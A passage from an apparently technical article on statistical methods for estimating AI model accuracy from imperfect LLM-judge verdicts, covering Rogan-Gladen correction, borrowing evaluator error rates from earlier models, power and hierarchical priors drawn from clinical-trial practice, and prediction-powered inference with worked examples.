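If the error rates are shared, this estimate is unbiased only when the weight is 1 / J. For the invented evaluator, that weight gives 0.333 + 1.25 × (0.60 − 0.367) = 0.625, the same as the Rogan-Gladen estimate.

PPI++ behaves differently when the labels come from the new model itself. The weight no longer has to remove bias, so the method can choose it to reduce variance. The best weight is then approximately

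accuracy × (1 − accuracy) × J / [pass rate × (1 − pass rate)],

which falls towards zero as J does. For the weak evaluator above, whose J on the new model is only 0.10, the weight would be about 0.10. Full borrowing gives the same evaluator's verdicts a weight of 1 / 0.30, or 3.3, because it relies on them to supply the whole difference between the old model and the new one.

### A confident answer with the wrong sign

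Fiedler simulated comparisons between two models with a true gap of five points. When the models' J differed by a constant 0.05, intervals based on shared error rates contained the true gap too rarely even at moderate J, and bias mattered more as J fell. In further simulations, the first model's J stayed at 0.3 while the second's rose. Full borrowing avoids the bias in the raw gap when J is equal for both models. Once the difference in J reached 0.3, however, full borrowing was more biased than the raw verdicts and its intervals were less reliable.

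Fiedler then compared two real models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The judge, Mistral Large, read each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct option. Fiedler treated Qwen as the current model, with labels for a third of the questions, and Gemma as a challenger with none. The 717 biology questions gave these results:

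| | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma minus Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 0.766 | 0.718 | +0.048 |
| Judge's sensitivity | 0.746 | 0.988 | −0.242 |
| Judge's specificity | 0.348 | 0.395 | −0.047 |
| Judge's J | 0.094 | 0.382 | −0.289 |
| Raw pass rate | 0.699 | 0.826 | −0.127 |
| Estimate using Qwen's error rates | 0.244 | 0.577 | −0.330 |

Gemma was the better model by nearly five points, but full borrowing put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from −0.493 to −0.194. The raw verdicts already put Gemma behind, with a difference of −0.127, and dividing that by Qwen's J of 0.382 produced the much larger deficit.

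Most of the error came from a difference in sensitivity, since the judge rejected about a quarter of Gemma's correct answers but only about 1% of Qwen's. With the table's error rates, the formula for the shift predicts that Gemma's estimated accuracy would be about 46 points too low, and it was 52 points too low. Qwen's estimate was 14 points too low even though it used Qwen's own labels, which shows that the correction is unstable when J is small.

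A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, did somewhat better, with a J of 0.181 on Gemma 3 and 0.528 on Qwen. It still ranked the two models in the wrong order, with an estimate of −0.218 and an interval from −0.341 to −0.117. Using separate error rates for each model removed the confident mistake with Mistral Large, but the interval then ran from −0.635 to +0.528, too wide to show which model was better. PPI++ with labels from both models correctly put Gemma 3 ahead but overestimated its lead at about 15 points.

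Biology was the worst of the four subjects that Fiedler tested, but full borrowing did badly in the others too. On engineering questions with Mistral Large as judge, Gemma's true lead was 1.2 points, but the raw scores gave it a lead of 9.3 and full borrowing increased that to 20.8. On law questions, the raw gap of 2.5 points was almost exactly right because the judge overrated both models by similar amounts, but full borrowing increased it to 12.6. In all eight combinations of subject and judge, including those for mathematics, where the models were nearly tied, full borrowing moved the estimated gap further from the truth.

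### Old error rates on new versions of agents

Li tested full borrowing on a decision that developers regularly face, whether a new version of an agent is better than the last. For each of the 20 pairs of successive coding agents, Li estimated a judge's error rates on the old version and used them to correct the new version's pass rate. With three judges, this made 60 comparisons.

Full borrowing was worse than simply subtracting one raw pass rate from the other in 59 of the 60. The average error in the estimated improvement rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points:

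| Judge | Average error, raw verdicts | Average error, old version's error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 3.3 points | 20.3 points |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.9 points | 21.8 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 5.1 points | 16.5 points |

The judges' median J on these pairs was only 0.19 to 0.38, so the correction multiplied any shift by roughly three to five. In 35% of the comparisons, it produced a success rate below 0 or above 1, which Li replaced with the nearest possible value. Excluding those comparisons made little difference to the result. When Li resampled the tasks to measure uncertainty, the correction was undefined in about a quarter of the resamples because at least one old version's J was zero or below.

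Some of this damage would have occurred even if the judges' errors had not depended on the agent. Dividing by a small J magnifies sampling error as well as real shifts, and when versions are close, the correction has little shrinkage to undo. Li simulated such judges in two ways, first by again shuffling verdicts among comparable patches, and then by drawing verdicts at random using the judge's overall error rates. Full borrowing multiplied the average error by 1.71 in the first simulation and 1.47 in the second. In the real data it multiplied the error by 5.20, more than in any of the 200 runs of either simulation. Noise therefore accounts for part of the increase, but changes in the judges' error rates must account for much of it.

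The factor of five applies to comparisons, not to correcting a single score. Subtracting two raw pass rates cancels much of their shared bias, while a single pass rate keeps all of it. With Gemini's median error rates, an agent that solved 65% of the tasks would get a raw pass rate of about 82%. The raw pass rate and the one corrected with old error rates would then both be poor estimates.

The increase was smaller elsewhere. For Claude Opus 5.5's partial set of coding verdicts, the average error was 3.5 points with raw verdicts and 5.2 with full borrowing. On AgentRewardBench, the average error across 15 evaluators rose from 4.3 to 6.7 points, and full borrowing was worse in 58% of 180 comparisons. The evaluators there separated good attempts from bad much better, with an average J of 0.55 to 0.67 depending on the tasks, so the division added less error. In the matching simulations, where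 evaluators treated all agents alike, full borrowing multiplied the average error by 0.85 or 1.00, so it would have been slightly helpful or harmless if the error rates had carried over.

The customer-service conversations were at the other extreme. GPT-6 Sol's J on the shop tasks was 0.11, and full borrowing was worse in all 16 comparisons. Its errors averaged 28 points on the airline tasks and 46 on the shop tasks. Li had no suitable simulation for repeated attempts at the same task, so the share of these errors due to noise is unknown.

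### When full borrowing helps

For a single model, the raw pass rate contains two errors. One comes from the shift in the evaluator's error rates, and the other is the bias the evaluator would have at that model's accuracy even if those rates had not changed. Full borrowing removes this bias but divides the error from the shift by J, so it is most useful when the evaluator has a large, stable bias. For example, suppose a lenient evaluator has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70, and a new model has an accuracy of 0.40. If the false acceptance rate rises from 0.30 to 0.35, the pass rate is 0.57, which is 17 points too high. Full borrowing gives 0.45, which is 5 points too high.

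A high J limits the harm if the old error rates no longer hold. Dividing by J makes the shift a quarter larger when J is 0.80 and more than triples it when J is 0.30. But an evaluator with a high J also has less bias to remove, so the possible gain is smaller.

In a comparison, the size of the true gap matters as well. If the old model's success rate is known and the shift favours the better model, as it usually did on Li's coding tasks, full borrowing beats the raw gap only when

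shift < true gap × J × (1 − J) / (1 + J).

When the shift favours the better model and J is 0.80, full borrowing helps only if the shift is below about 1.8 points for a true gap of 20 points. For a gap of 5 points, the limit is under half a point. The condition is looser when the shift favours the worse model, because full borrowing then helps as long as the better model still leads in the raw verdicts.

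Judges also rank models most reliably when the gap between them is large. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) compared a judge's raw scores for 25 configurations of customer-service agents with their actual success rates. The judge gave the worse agent the higher score in 31% of pairs whose success rates differed by less than ten points, but in under 1% of other pairs. Among the stronger half of the agents, where a developer is likely to look for its next release, 55% of pairs differed by less than ten points.

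Borrowed error rates can also help assess individual outputs. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, used AgentRewardBench to turn two weak evaluators' verdicts into probabilities of success, each time leaving out the agent under evaluation. The probabilities had a lower average squared error than the raw verdicts in all eight combinations of evaluator and agent. This is evidence that old labels can inform judgements about a new agent, but the test is easier than Li's. A verdict that is right 80% of the time has an average squared error of 0.20 if treated as certain and 0.16 if treated as an 80% probability. Predictions for individual outputs can therefore improve while the estimate of the agent's overall success rate remains badly wrong.

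## Turning the record into a prior

A team that only partly trusts its record must decide how much weight to give it, and should do so before seeing the audit results. In the running example, this decision alone can move the new model's estimated accuracy from 0.49 to 0.61. A team that already knew the results could easily convince itself that whichever figure it preferred was right.

### Which past labels qualify

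The team first has to decide which old labels belong in the record at all. Clinical researchers face the same choice when they add patients from earlier trials to the control group of a new one. In 1976 the statistician Stuart Pocock set six conditions for using such *historical controls*, and they translate fairly directly:

| Pocock's condition for past patients | Equivalent for an evaluator's record |
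|---|---|
| They received the same, precisely defined treatment as the new controls | Same evaluator version, prompt and settings |
| They took part in a recent study with the same eligibility rules | Recent outputs, from the same type of task |
| The study assessed results in the same way | Same labelling rule |
| Their important characteristics were similar | Similar mix of difficulty, length and kinds of failure |
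| The same organisation ran the study, with largely the same investigators | Same labellers, or the same tests |
| Nothing else suggests that results would differ | No reason to expect different errors on the new model |

A team can check most of these in its own files and repair some mismatches, for example by rerunning a changed evaluator on the old outputs or keeping only the labels from similar tasks. *Qualify-Then-Borrow* (2026), a framework for clinical trials, puts such repairs before any comparison of outcomes. Suppose a new trial admits only patients who have had at most two earlier lines of treatment, but an old registry includes everyone. If the registry recorded past treatments, researchers can apply the new rule to the old patients. Otherwise, they may be unable to repair the mismatch. To keep such repairs possible, a team should store each label with the output, evaluator version,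 prompt, task and labelling rule.

A change of labelling rule is easy to miss. In the customer-service conversations, an evaluator's specificity measured against the database check is a different quantity from its specificity measured against the written policy, even if the two numbers are equal.

Better tests can have a similar effect. *A roadmap to using historical controls in clinical trials* describes "stage migration", in which more sensitive diagnosis changes how severe the disease typically is at a given stage. If a team's new tests catch subtle failures that the old tests missed, the outputs with those failures move from the good class to the failed class. The evaluator's measured specificity may then fall even though its verdicts are the same.

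Pocock's last condition is the hardest to meet. *Combining Real-World and Randomized Control Trial Data Using Data-Adaptive Weighting* (2021) says it is unlikely to hold completely when the past data come from routine health records, because routine care and trial care differ in many ways. An evaluation team has a similar problem. Li found that false acceptance rose with success rate, which is a reason to expect the evaluator to make different errors on a stronger model. Taken literally, the condition would rule out most borrowing for new models.

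*The Use of External Controls in FDA Regulatory Decision Making* notes that Pocock meant his conditions for a specialised purpose, combining past controls with randomised ones, and that later researchers called them stringent. In *Summarising salient information on historical controls*, Hatswell, Freemantle and colleagues (2020) observe that past data only occasionally meet the conditions exactly. Instead of applying yes-or-no conditions, they ask how the studies differ and choose the statistical treatment to match. They recommend discarding data with irreconcilable differences, pooling data only from what is essentially the same study, and adjusting or discounting anything in between.

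If the labelling rule has changed and nobody can relabel the old outputs, the team should leave them out of the prior. If the only known difference is that the new model is more capable, the old labels still carry some information, so the team can include them but give them less weight.

### What a drug regulator asks of borrowed evidence

*Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), sets out what the agency expects from companies that borrow evidence in this way. It came out as a draft on 12 January 2026, with 60 days for comments, and appears not to have become final since. Penn (2026) still called it a draft in October, in *bayprior*, a description of software for justifying priors. Even a final version would be a set of recommendations without legal force.

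Under the draft, a company should justify borrowing by showing that the past data are relevant and explaining why alternatives without borrowing would not be feasible. An evaluation team should do the same, because sometimes it could pay for more labels instead.

The company should also set its rules for selecting past studies before it searches for them, so that it can't pick the favourable ones. If a judge did badly on one of five earlier models and the team drops that model as an outlier, the remaining four reliability estimates will agree closely, and the prior will be too optimistic and too narrow.

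The draft explains why earlier results need a discount, using the example of a drug tested in children after it has worked in adults. If the adult results counted in full, they would often meet the criteria for success before any child had received the drug, and the children's results could rarely change the conclusion. The FDA therefore suggests a prior centred on a benefit similar to that seen in adults, but wider than the full adult results would give. Its reviewers accepted borrowing from adults in supporting analyses for two diabetes drugs, empagliflozin and linagliptin, because the underlying disease process is similar in children, although the disease progresses differently.

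For an evaluator, the equivalent argument would be that the new model fails in much the same ways as the old one. Without that argument, a record of 200 old failures can outweigh an audit of 30 new ones, just as adult data can outweigh a small trial in children.

### Raising the old likelihood to a power

The *power prior*, which Joseph Ibrahim and Ming-Hui Chen proposed in 2000, is a simple way to apply a discount. It starts from the likelihood, which measures how probable the observed data would be at each possible value of an unknown quantity. For an evaluator that rejected 180 of 200 failed outputs, the likelihood of a specificity s is proportional to

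s¹⁸⁰ × (1 − s)²⁰.

The power prior raises this to a power a between 0 and 1. Both exponents shrink by the same factor, so the result has the same shape as the likelihood from a smaller record with the same nine-to-one ratio. Starting from a flat prior, the record becomes

Beta(1 + 180a, 1 + 20a).

At a = 1 this is full borrowing, and at a = 0 the record drops out. The audit then adds its 21 rejections and 9 passes in the usual way:

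| Power | Prior before the audit | Effective sample size | Mean specificity after the audit | Standard deviation | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Beta(181, 21) | 202 | 0.87 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | Beta(91, 11) | 102 | 0.85 | 0.03 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | Beta(19, 3) | 22 | 0.77 | 0.06 | 0.55 |
| 0 | Beta(1, 1) | 2 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.49 |

The last column puts each mean specificity into the Rogan-Gladen correction, with the pass rate at 0.60 and the sensitivity still at 0.90.

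The *effective sample size* of a prior is the number of fresh labels that would carry as much information as the prior. For a beta distribution, it is usually the sum of the two parameters (Ji, 2026, *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*). Chen, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *From priors to performance*, approximate it for a power prior as the power times the number of past observations, which gives 200, 100, 20 and 0 here. The table's figures are two higher because the flat prior counts as two observations.

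Halving the weight of the record barely changes the answer, because 100 old labels still outweigh 30 new ones. In this example, the record and the audit would have equal influence at a power of 0.14, where the prior is worth 30 labels. A discount that sounds severe may therefore have little effect, so a team should compare the prior's effective sample size with the size of its audit before choosing a power.

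The effective sample size also makes the choice easier to discuss. *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data* lists "how many additional patients does the historical data provide" among the questions in Pocock's paper. An evaluation team can ask how many labelled failures from the new model it would accept in exchange for its entire record. If the answer is about 20, a power of 0.1 is roughly right. A team that prefers to think in ranges can convert a mean and a standard deviation:

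effective sample size = mean × (1 − mean) / variance − 1.

For example, an expected specificity of 0.85 with a standard deviation of 0.07 is worth about 25 labels.

Sensitivity needs its own prior. The invented record has 100 good outputs, of which the evaluator passed 90, so a power of *a* gives Beta(1 + 90*a*, 1 + 10*a*). The two powers can differ. A team that expects the new model's failures to be more deceptive but its successes to resemble the old model's could use a power of 0.1 for specificity and 0.5 for sensitivity.

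One limitation of the power prior is that it borrows the same amount regardless of the audit results. A later section covers methods that adjust the discount to those results. Fixed discounts are now the exception in medical statistics. In *Statistical methods for extrapolation from one population to another*, Wang, Mercier and colleagues (2026) found 184 Bayesian methods for borrowing between patient populations, and only 20 of them fixed the weight in advance.

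The power also changes the prior's width but leaves its peak at 0.90. This is appropriate if the evaluator is as likely to do better on the new model as to do worse. If the team expects it to do worse, a discount doesn't express that belief and only lets the audit correct the overly high peak more quickly.

### Several earlier models

Unlike a single model's record, a record that covers several models provides evidence of how much the evaluator's error rates vary between models. Suppose the team has also labelled 200 failures from each of two later models, and the evaluator passed 28 and 40 of them. With the original 20 in 200, its false acceptance rates on the three models are 10%, 14% and 20%.

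Adding all 600 failures together would give 88 passes, or about 15%. But that treats them as 600 draws from a single rate, which would make the prior far too confident if each model has its own. A *hierarchical model* gives each model a separate rate and assumes that the rates come from a common distribution. Statisticians usually work with log-odds, ln[p / (1 − p)], which turn a rate p between 0 and 1 into a number with no upper or lower limit. The hierarchical model is then

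log-odds of false acceptance on model k ~ Normal(μ, τ²),

where μ is the centre of the distribution and τ is the *between-model spread*. If τ is 0, every model has the same rate and the team can pool its labels. If τ is very large, past models reveal almost nothing about the next one.

The new model's rate is another draw from the same distribution. The *meta-analytic-predictive prior* is the hierarchical model's prediction for that draw, based only on the earlier models' data. Chen and colleagues point out that a team can therefore specify the whole prior before seeing any new results.

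To see how the spread affects the prediction, suppose we know τ. Model k's observed log-odds have a sampling variance vₖ of about 1 / [nₖ pₖ (1 − pₖ)], where nₖ is its number of labelled failures and pₖ its observed false acceptance rate. With a flat prior on μ, the variance of the prediction is

τ² + 1 / Σ [1 / (vₖ + τ²)].

The first term is the new model's departure from the centre, and the second is the uncertainty about the centre. More labels on the old models shrink only the second term. With K earlier models, the variance cannot fall below τ² × (1 + 1/K), however many labels each one has.

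Applied to the three invented models, the formula gives very different priors for different spreads:

| Assumed spread (τ) | Centre of the prediction | 95% interval for the new model | Approximate effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15% | 11% to 20% | 290 |
| 0.35 | 14% | 7% to 28% | 46 |
| 1.0 | 14% | 2% to 62% | 6 |

The same 600 labels are worth nearly 300 fresh ones or only six, depending on a number that the team may not know.

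In practice, the team also puts a prior on τ and averages over the values that remain plausible. Penn does this for three past clinical trials and predicts a response rate of about 30% in a new trial, with a 95% interval from 18% to 45% (log-odds of −0.86, from −1.52 to −0.21). Chen and colleagues warn that the scale of the prior on τ largely determines how much is borrowed from past data, so it deserves more thought than the rest of the model.

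*Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (Morandi, 2026) describes a hierarchical model for language-model judges that pools data across scoring rubrics, so the estimates for a rubric with only five labelled examples can draw on data from the others. But the method assumes that the labelled examples come from the same distribution as the outputs to be corrected, and that neither the judge nor the human raters drift. A new model may violate the first assumption even if the judge stays the same, so pooling across rubrics does not replace pooling across models.

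### Why a few models barely determine the spread

Estimating a spread takes many more models than estimating an average. Even if unlimited labels gave each model's exact rate, and the log-odds of those rates followed a normal distribution, a 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation would run from 0.52 to 6.3 times the observed one with three models, from 0.57 to 3.7 times with four, and from 0.69 to 1.8 times with ten.

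With real data, sampling error makes this worse, because some of the differences between the observed rates are due to chance. The log-odds of the three invented rates have a standard deviation of about 0.41. After subtracting the part that sampling error would explain, the estimated spread is about 0.35, but a rough 95% interval runs from nearly 0 to about 2.5. That interval covers every row of the table above, so we can't tell from the data whether to count the record as hundreds of labels or a handful.

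*On Quantification of Borrowing of Information in Hierarchical Bayesian Models* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Pati, 2025) shows the same limit for an estimator that pulls each group's average towards the overall average by an amount that depends on the data. The pull is proportional to the number of groups minus three, so the estimator needs at least four groups to pool at all. When there are more groups and their true values are correlated, this kind of pooling usually works better than pulling each average towards a value fixed in advance. Three earlier models are too few to benefit from pooling without an outside assumption about the spread.

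An antibody survey from the start of the Covid-19 pandemic shows how much can depend on that assumption. In Santa Clara County, California, 50 of 3,330 people (1.5%) tested positive. Andrew Gelman and Bob Carpenter reanalysed the survey in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity* (2020). They had 13 earlier studies of the test's specificity, in which 3,308 of 3,324 samples without antibodies correctly tested negative. Results in individual studies ranged from 29 of 31 to 1,102 of 1,102. They had only three studies of sensitivity, in which 78 of 85, 27 of 37 and 25 of 35 samples correctly tested positive.

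Simply pooling the earlier studies gives a specificity of 99.5% and a sensitivity of 83%. With those values, the Rogan-Gladen correction estimates that about 1.2% of people had antibodies. But if the test's specificity in Santa Clara was 98.5%, which is within the range of the earlier studies, every positive result could have been false.

Gelman and Carpenter instead used hierarchical models for both error rates, treating the survey's rates as new draws from the two distributions. With a weak prior on the spreads, the interval for the share infected became very wide, mainly because three sensitivity studies could not rule out a much lower sensitivity in the survey. At a sensitivity of 30%, the same positive results would give a corrected share of 3.5%. A tighter prior on the spreads narrowed the interval considerably, but the added precision came from that assumption. Gelman and Carpenter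 concluded that the data could not settle the survey's claims about how many infections had gone unreported.

A team with three earlier models is in the same position as those sensitivity studies. It should disclose its prior on the spread, try a looser and a tighter one, and report how much the answer changes. In its draft, the FDA asks for this kind of sensitivity analysis whenever a prior is informative.

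### From a spread to a power

With only one earlier model, the data contain no information about the spread, so the team must assume a value. That assumption then determines the power. In the normal approximation, raising the likelihood to a power a multiplies the old estimate's variance v by 1/a. Under the hierarchical model, the old and the new rate each depart from the common centre with variance τ², so their difference has variance 2τ² and the prediction for the new model has variance v + 2τ². The two priors match when

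a = v / (v + 2τ²).

This follows from the normal versions of the two priors that Jin and Yin (2021) compare in *Unit Information Prior for Adaptive Information Borrowing from Multiple Historical Datasets*. For the invented record, v is 1 / (200 × 0.10 × 0.90), or 1/18, and the formula becomes

a = 1 / (1 + 36τ²).

The formula converts a power into a range of likely rates for the new model, which people can debate. Suppose the false acceptance rate on the old model was 10%. A power of 0.5 corresponds to a spread of 0.17, which means being 95% sure that the new model's rate lies between about 6.5% and 15%. A power of 0.1 corresponds to a spread of 0.5 and a range from about 3% to 31%. A power of 0.5 is therefore too high for a team that would not be astonished by a rate of 25%.

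The right power also depends on the size of the record. If the old model had 2,000 labelled failures instead of 200, a spread of 0.5 would call for a power of about 0.01 instead of 0.1. The effective sample size would rise only from 20 to 22. More labels on the old model reduce the uncertainty about its rate, but not about how far the new model's rate is from it. A team that keeps the same power while its record grows will gradually move back towards full borrowing.

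GPT-6 Sol's false acceptance rates on Li's 35 coding agents, from 2% to 69%, give a rough idea of how large the spread can be. If the log-odds were normally distributed, this range would suggest a spread of about 1.1. Two successive versions should usually be closer, because some of that spread is sampling error and some reflects the large differences in capability between the agents. But at a spread of 1, a record with a false acceptance rate of 10% is worth fewer than six labels from the new model, however long the record is.

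### When capability rises

A hierarchical model with a common centre treats the evaluated models as *exchangeable*, meaning that nothing known in advance suggests that the evaluator errs more on one than on another. The FDA draft's test is whether the values of the outcomes, seen without their labels, would help you guess which label belongs to which outcome. If they would, the outcomes are not exchangeable. The draft's example is a cancer drug aimed at a particular molecule, which doctors would expect to work better in patients whose tumours carry it.

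We can apply the test to false acceptance rates of 10%, 14% and 20% from three models of increasing capability. Anyone who expects stronger models to fail more convincingly would match the highest rate to the strongest model, so for that person the models aren't exchangeable. The data alone are weaker evidence against exchangeability, because three rates in random order would rise with capability one time in six.

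The difference matters because the new model is at one end of the sequence. Under exchangeability, the best prediction for its false acceptance rate is the average of the earlier ones, about 15%. But if the models are equally spaced in capability, a straight line through the three log-odds predicts 27% for the next one:

| Model | False acceptance rate | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | −2.20 |
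| Second | 14% | −1.82 |
| Third | 20% | −1.39 |
| Next, from the average rate | 15% | −1.76 |
| Next, from the line | 27% | −0.99 |

Centring the prior on the average of the past estimates means expecting the evaluator to do better on the new model than on the previous one. If its reliability really is declining from model to model, that expectation is too high.

One remedy is to add capability to the hierarchical model as a predictor:

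log-odds of false acceptance on model k ~ Normal(α + β × capabilityₖ, τ²).

Only the models' departures from the line now need to be exchangeable, not the models themselves. Hatswell and colleagues call the equivalent condition for patient characteristics conditional exchangeability. The FDA describes a similar adjustment for a proposed trial in children with multiple sclerosis, in which the sponsor modelled how relapse rates vary with age to make data from adults more relevant.

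Extrapolating the line adds uncertainty because the new model is beyond the range of the data. Even if the line is exactly right and sampling error is the only source of error, the 95% interval around the 27% prediction runs from about 17% to 40%. If individual models also depart from the line with a spread of 0.2, the interval widens to between 13% and 48%. The 600 old labels then provide about as much information as 23 new ones.

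Those intervals still assume that the relationship is a straight line in the log-odds, and three points can barely test that assumption. For an equally spaced model, a straight line through the percentages predicts 25% instead of 27%. The prediction also depends on how the team measures capability, because release dates, benchmark scores and training compute would space the same models differently. If the gap to the new model is twice as large as the earlier gaps, the log-odds line predicts 36% instead of 27%. The team should therefore choose its measure before looking at how well each one fits.

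A trend may also not hold for the new model. If that model is the first trained against the evaluator, or the first to produce a new kind of output, the earlier models may be a poor guide even if they fit a line well. A team that expects a shift but doesn't trust a linear trend to predict it could instead add an explicit bias term, which the FDA draft allows when there is reliable evidence of the bias or reason to suspect one. For example, the team might centre the prior on a false acceptance rate of 25% and make it wide enough to include the old average.

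The choice of centre still affects the estimates after the audit. With a normal approximation, combining the exchangeable prior at a spread of 0.35 with the audit's 21 rejections in 30 gives a specificity of about 0.78 and an estimated accuracy of 0.56. The trend prior with a spread of 0.2 gives about 0.71 and 0.51. If the earlier rates had risen by chance and the new model's true rate were 15%, the trend prior would instead start too high, and the audit would have to correct it downward. With the prior weighted at about 23 labels, an audit of 30 failures would have slightly more influence on the result than the prior.

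## Labelling the new model's outputs

The audit in the running example found 30 failed outputs, of which the evaluator had rejected 21. To find them, the team would draw outputs of the new model at random and pay for a reference label on each. If the model's true accuracy is 0.50 and the evaluator's sensitivity is still 0.90, 60 random labels would typically give these counts:

| | Evaluator passes | Evaluator rejects | Total |
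|---|---|---|---|
| Good outputs | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| Failed outputs | 9 | 21 | 30 |

Besides measuring the evaluator's error rates, these labels give a direct estimate of the model's accuracy, 30 / 60 = 0.50, with a standard error of 6.5 percentage points. This estimate requires a random sample but no assumptions about the evaluator.

### When failures are rare

The team can estimate specificity only from failed outputs, and it can't tell which outputs failed until it has labelled them. Finding 30 failures takes about 60 labels on randomly chosen outputs if the new model's accuracy is 50%, 150 at 80%, 600 at 95% and 3,000 at 99%.

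Past reliability estimates may not hold for the strongest models, because the 200 failures on record came from weaker models, and on the coding tasks Li found that stronger agents' failures were harder to spot. Yet reusing those estimates would save the most labelling for the strongest models, since finding each new failure takes 20 labels or more.

A rise in false acceptance barely changes a strong model's estimated accuracy, because the model has few failures, but it can still make the estimated failure rate badly wrong. If false acceptance rises from 0.10 to 0.30 at a true accuracy of 95%, full borrowing puts the failure rate at 3.75% instead of 5%, which is a quarter too low. A team that wants only the accuracy may not need the specificity, since labelling 600 randomly chosen outputs would estimate accuracy directly, with a standard error of 0.9 percentage points.

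### Sampling by the evaluator's verdict

A cheaper way to find failures is to look where the evaluator has already rejected outputs. Take 10,000 outputs from a model with 95% accuracy, and an evaluator with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70. The team labels 100 of the passes and 100 of the rejections:

| | Passes | Rejections |
|---|---|---|
| All outputs | 8,700 | 1,300 |
| Failures among them | 150 | 350 |
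| Outputs labelled | 100 | 100 |
| Failures found, typically | 2 | 27 |
| Outputs that each label represents | 87 | 13 |

The 200 labelled outputs include 29 failures, compared with about ten in a random sample of the same size. But calculating specificity directly from these labels gives 27 / 29, or 93%, which is too high because the team looked for failures among the outputs that the evaluator had rejected. If it had labelled only rejected outputs, the estimated specificity would have been 100% whatever the evaluator's true rate. The same selection makes the estimated sensitivity too low, at 98 / (98 + 73), or 57%.

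To remove this bias, the team divides each labelled output's contribution by the chance that it would be labelled, a rule that also appears in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026). Each labelled pass then counts as 87 outputs and each labelled rejection as 13. The specificity becomes

(27 × 13) / (27 × 13 + 2 × 87) = 0.67,

close to the true 0.70, and the sensitivity returns to 0.90.

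Reweighting removes the bias but leaves a lot of noise. One failure fewer among the labelled passes would have moved the specificity to 0.80, and one more would have moved it to 0.57. Failures that the evaluator accepted are scarce, and sampling rejections finds none of them. The raw counts also can't be used directly in the beta update from the earlier sections, which assumes that the labelled failures are a random sample of all failures.

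### Splitting labels between good and failed outputs

Lee and colleagues ask how many labels of each kind a team should collect if it plans to use them in the Rogan-Gladen correction. They start with a pilot of, for example, ten good and ten failed outputs, which gives rough error rates. The remaining labels then aim for the ratio

failed / good ≈ (1 / pass rate − 1) × √[(1 − specificity) / (1 − sensitivity)].

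For the invented model, with a pass rate of 0.60, this ratio is 1.15, or about 32 failed and 28 good outputs out of 60. For the model with 95% accuracy, it is about one failed output to four good ones. The rule assumes that both error rates are close to zero. The full variance formula, with the error rates above, gives about one to twelve. With either method, a team estimating a strong model's accuracy needs far fewer failed outputs than it would with an equal split.

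Lee and colleagues illustrate the drawback of an equal split with a judge whose sensitivity is 0.90 and specificity is 0.70. At a pass rate of 0.30, about 200 labels bring the length of the 95% interval for the accuracy below 0.1. The adaptive split gives shorter intervals than the equal split for the same number of labels.

That figure shouldn't serve as a general labelling budget. If a judge wrongly accepts 30% of failures and passes 30% of outputs, the estimated accuracy is zero, and the method cuts off the part of the interval below zero. At a pass rate of 0.60 and an accuracy of 0.50, the variance formula requires about 640 equally split labels. Counting the good outputs in a random sample would reach the same precision with about 380 labels.

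### Adjusting the labels with the evaluator's verdicts

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) makes better use of a random audit. It starts from the accuracy in the audit and corrects for the luck of the draw, using the evaluator's verdicts on the outputs that nobody labelled:

estimate = audit accuracy + weight × (pass rate on unlabelled outputs − pass rate in the audit).

Suppose that, by chance, the sample of 60 had contained slightly too many good outputs, with 32 good and 39 passed by the evaluator. The audit accuracy is 32/60 = 0.533, but the sample's pass rate of 0.65 is above the 0.60 on the other outputs, which suggests that the sample contains too many good ones. With a weight of 0.625, the estimate drops to 0.533 − 0.625 × (0.65 − 0.60) = 0.502.

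Both pass rates come from the same model, so their difference averages zero over repeated draws. The estimate is therefore unbiased for any weight fixed in advance, even if the evaluator's errors differ completely from those in the record.

The original PPI sets the weight to 1. In *PPI++* (2023), Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic derive the weight that minimises the variance. With an accuracy of 0.50, a J of 0.60 and a pass rate of 0.60, the formula given earlier gives a weight of 0.50 × 0.50 × 0.60 / (0.60 × 0.40) = 0.625.

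If the evaluator cannot tell good outputs from bad, this weight is zero and the estimate uses only the labels. Plain PPI lacks this protection and can do worse than the labels alone. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) states that this happens when the variance of the verdict exceeds twice its covariance with the label. With many unlabelled outputs, this means the best weight is below one half.

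The standard errors from 60 random labels, in percentage points, show the difference. Both columns assume an accuracy of 0.50, a pass rate of 0.60 and unlimited unlabelled outputs:

| Method | Evaluator with J = 0.60 | Evaluator with J = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| PPI | 5.6 | 8.6 |
| PPI++ | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, error rates from the same audit | 8.3 | 63 |

*Prediction-Powered Conditional Inference* (2026) extends the tuned method to averages at particular values of the inputs. In its simulations, the mean weight on predictions also fell, from 0.686 when they were good to 0.083 when they were uninformative. With uninformative predictions, the tuned interval was 1.135 wide, compared with 1.159 for labels alone and 1.886 for predictions at full weight.

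### The most efficient estimate

The Rogan-Gladen correction was the method that held up when the share of good outputs changed. It is weak here, as the table's last row shows, because it uses only the audit's error rates and ignores the audit's own count of good outputs. Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that, with randomly drawn labels and an imperfect evaluator that is better than chance, it has a larger variance than even plain PPI in large samples.

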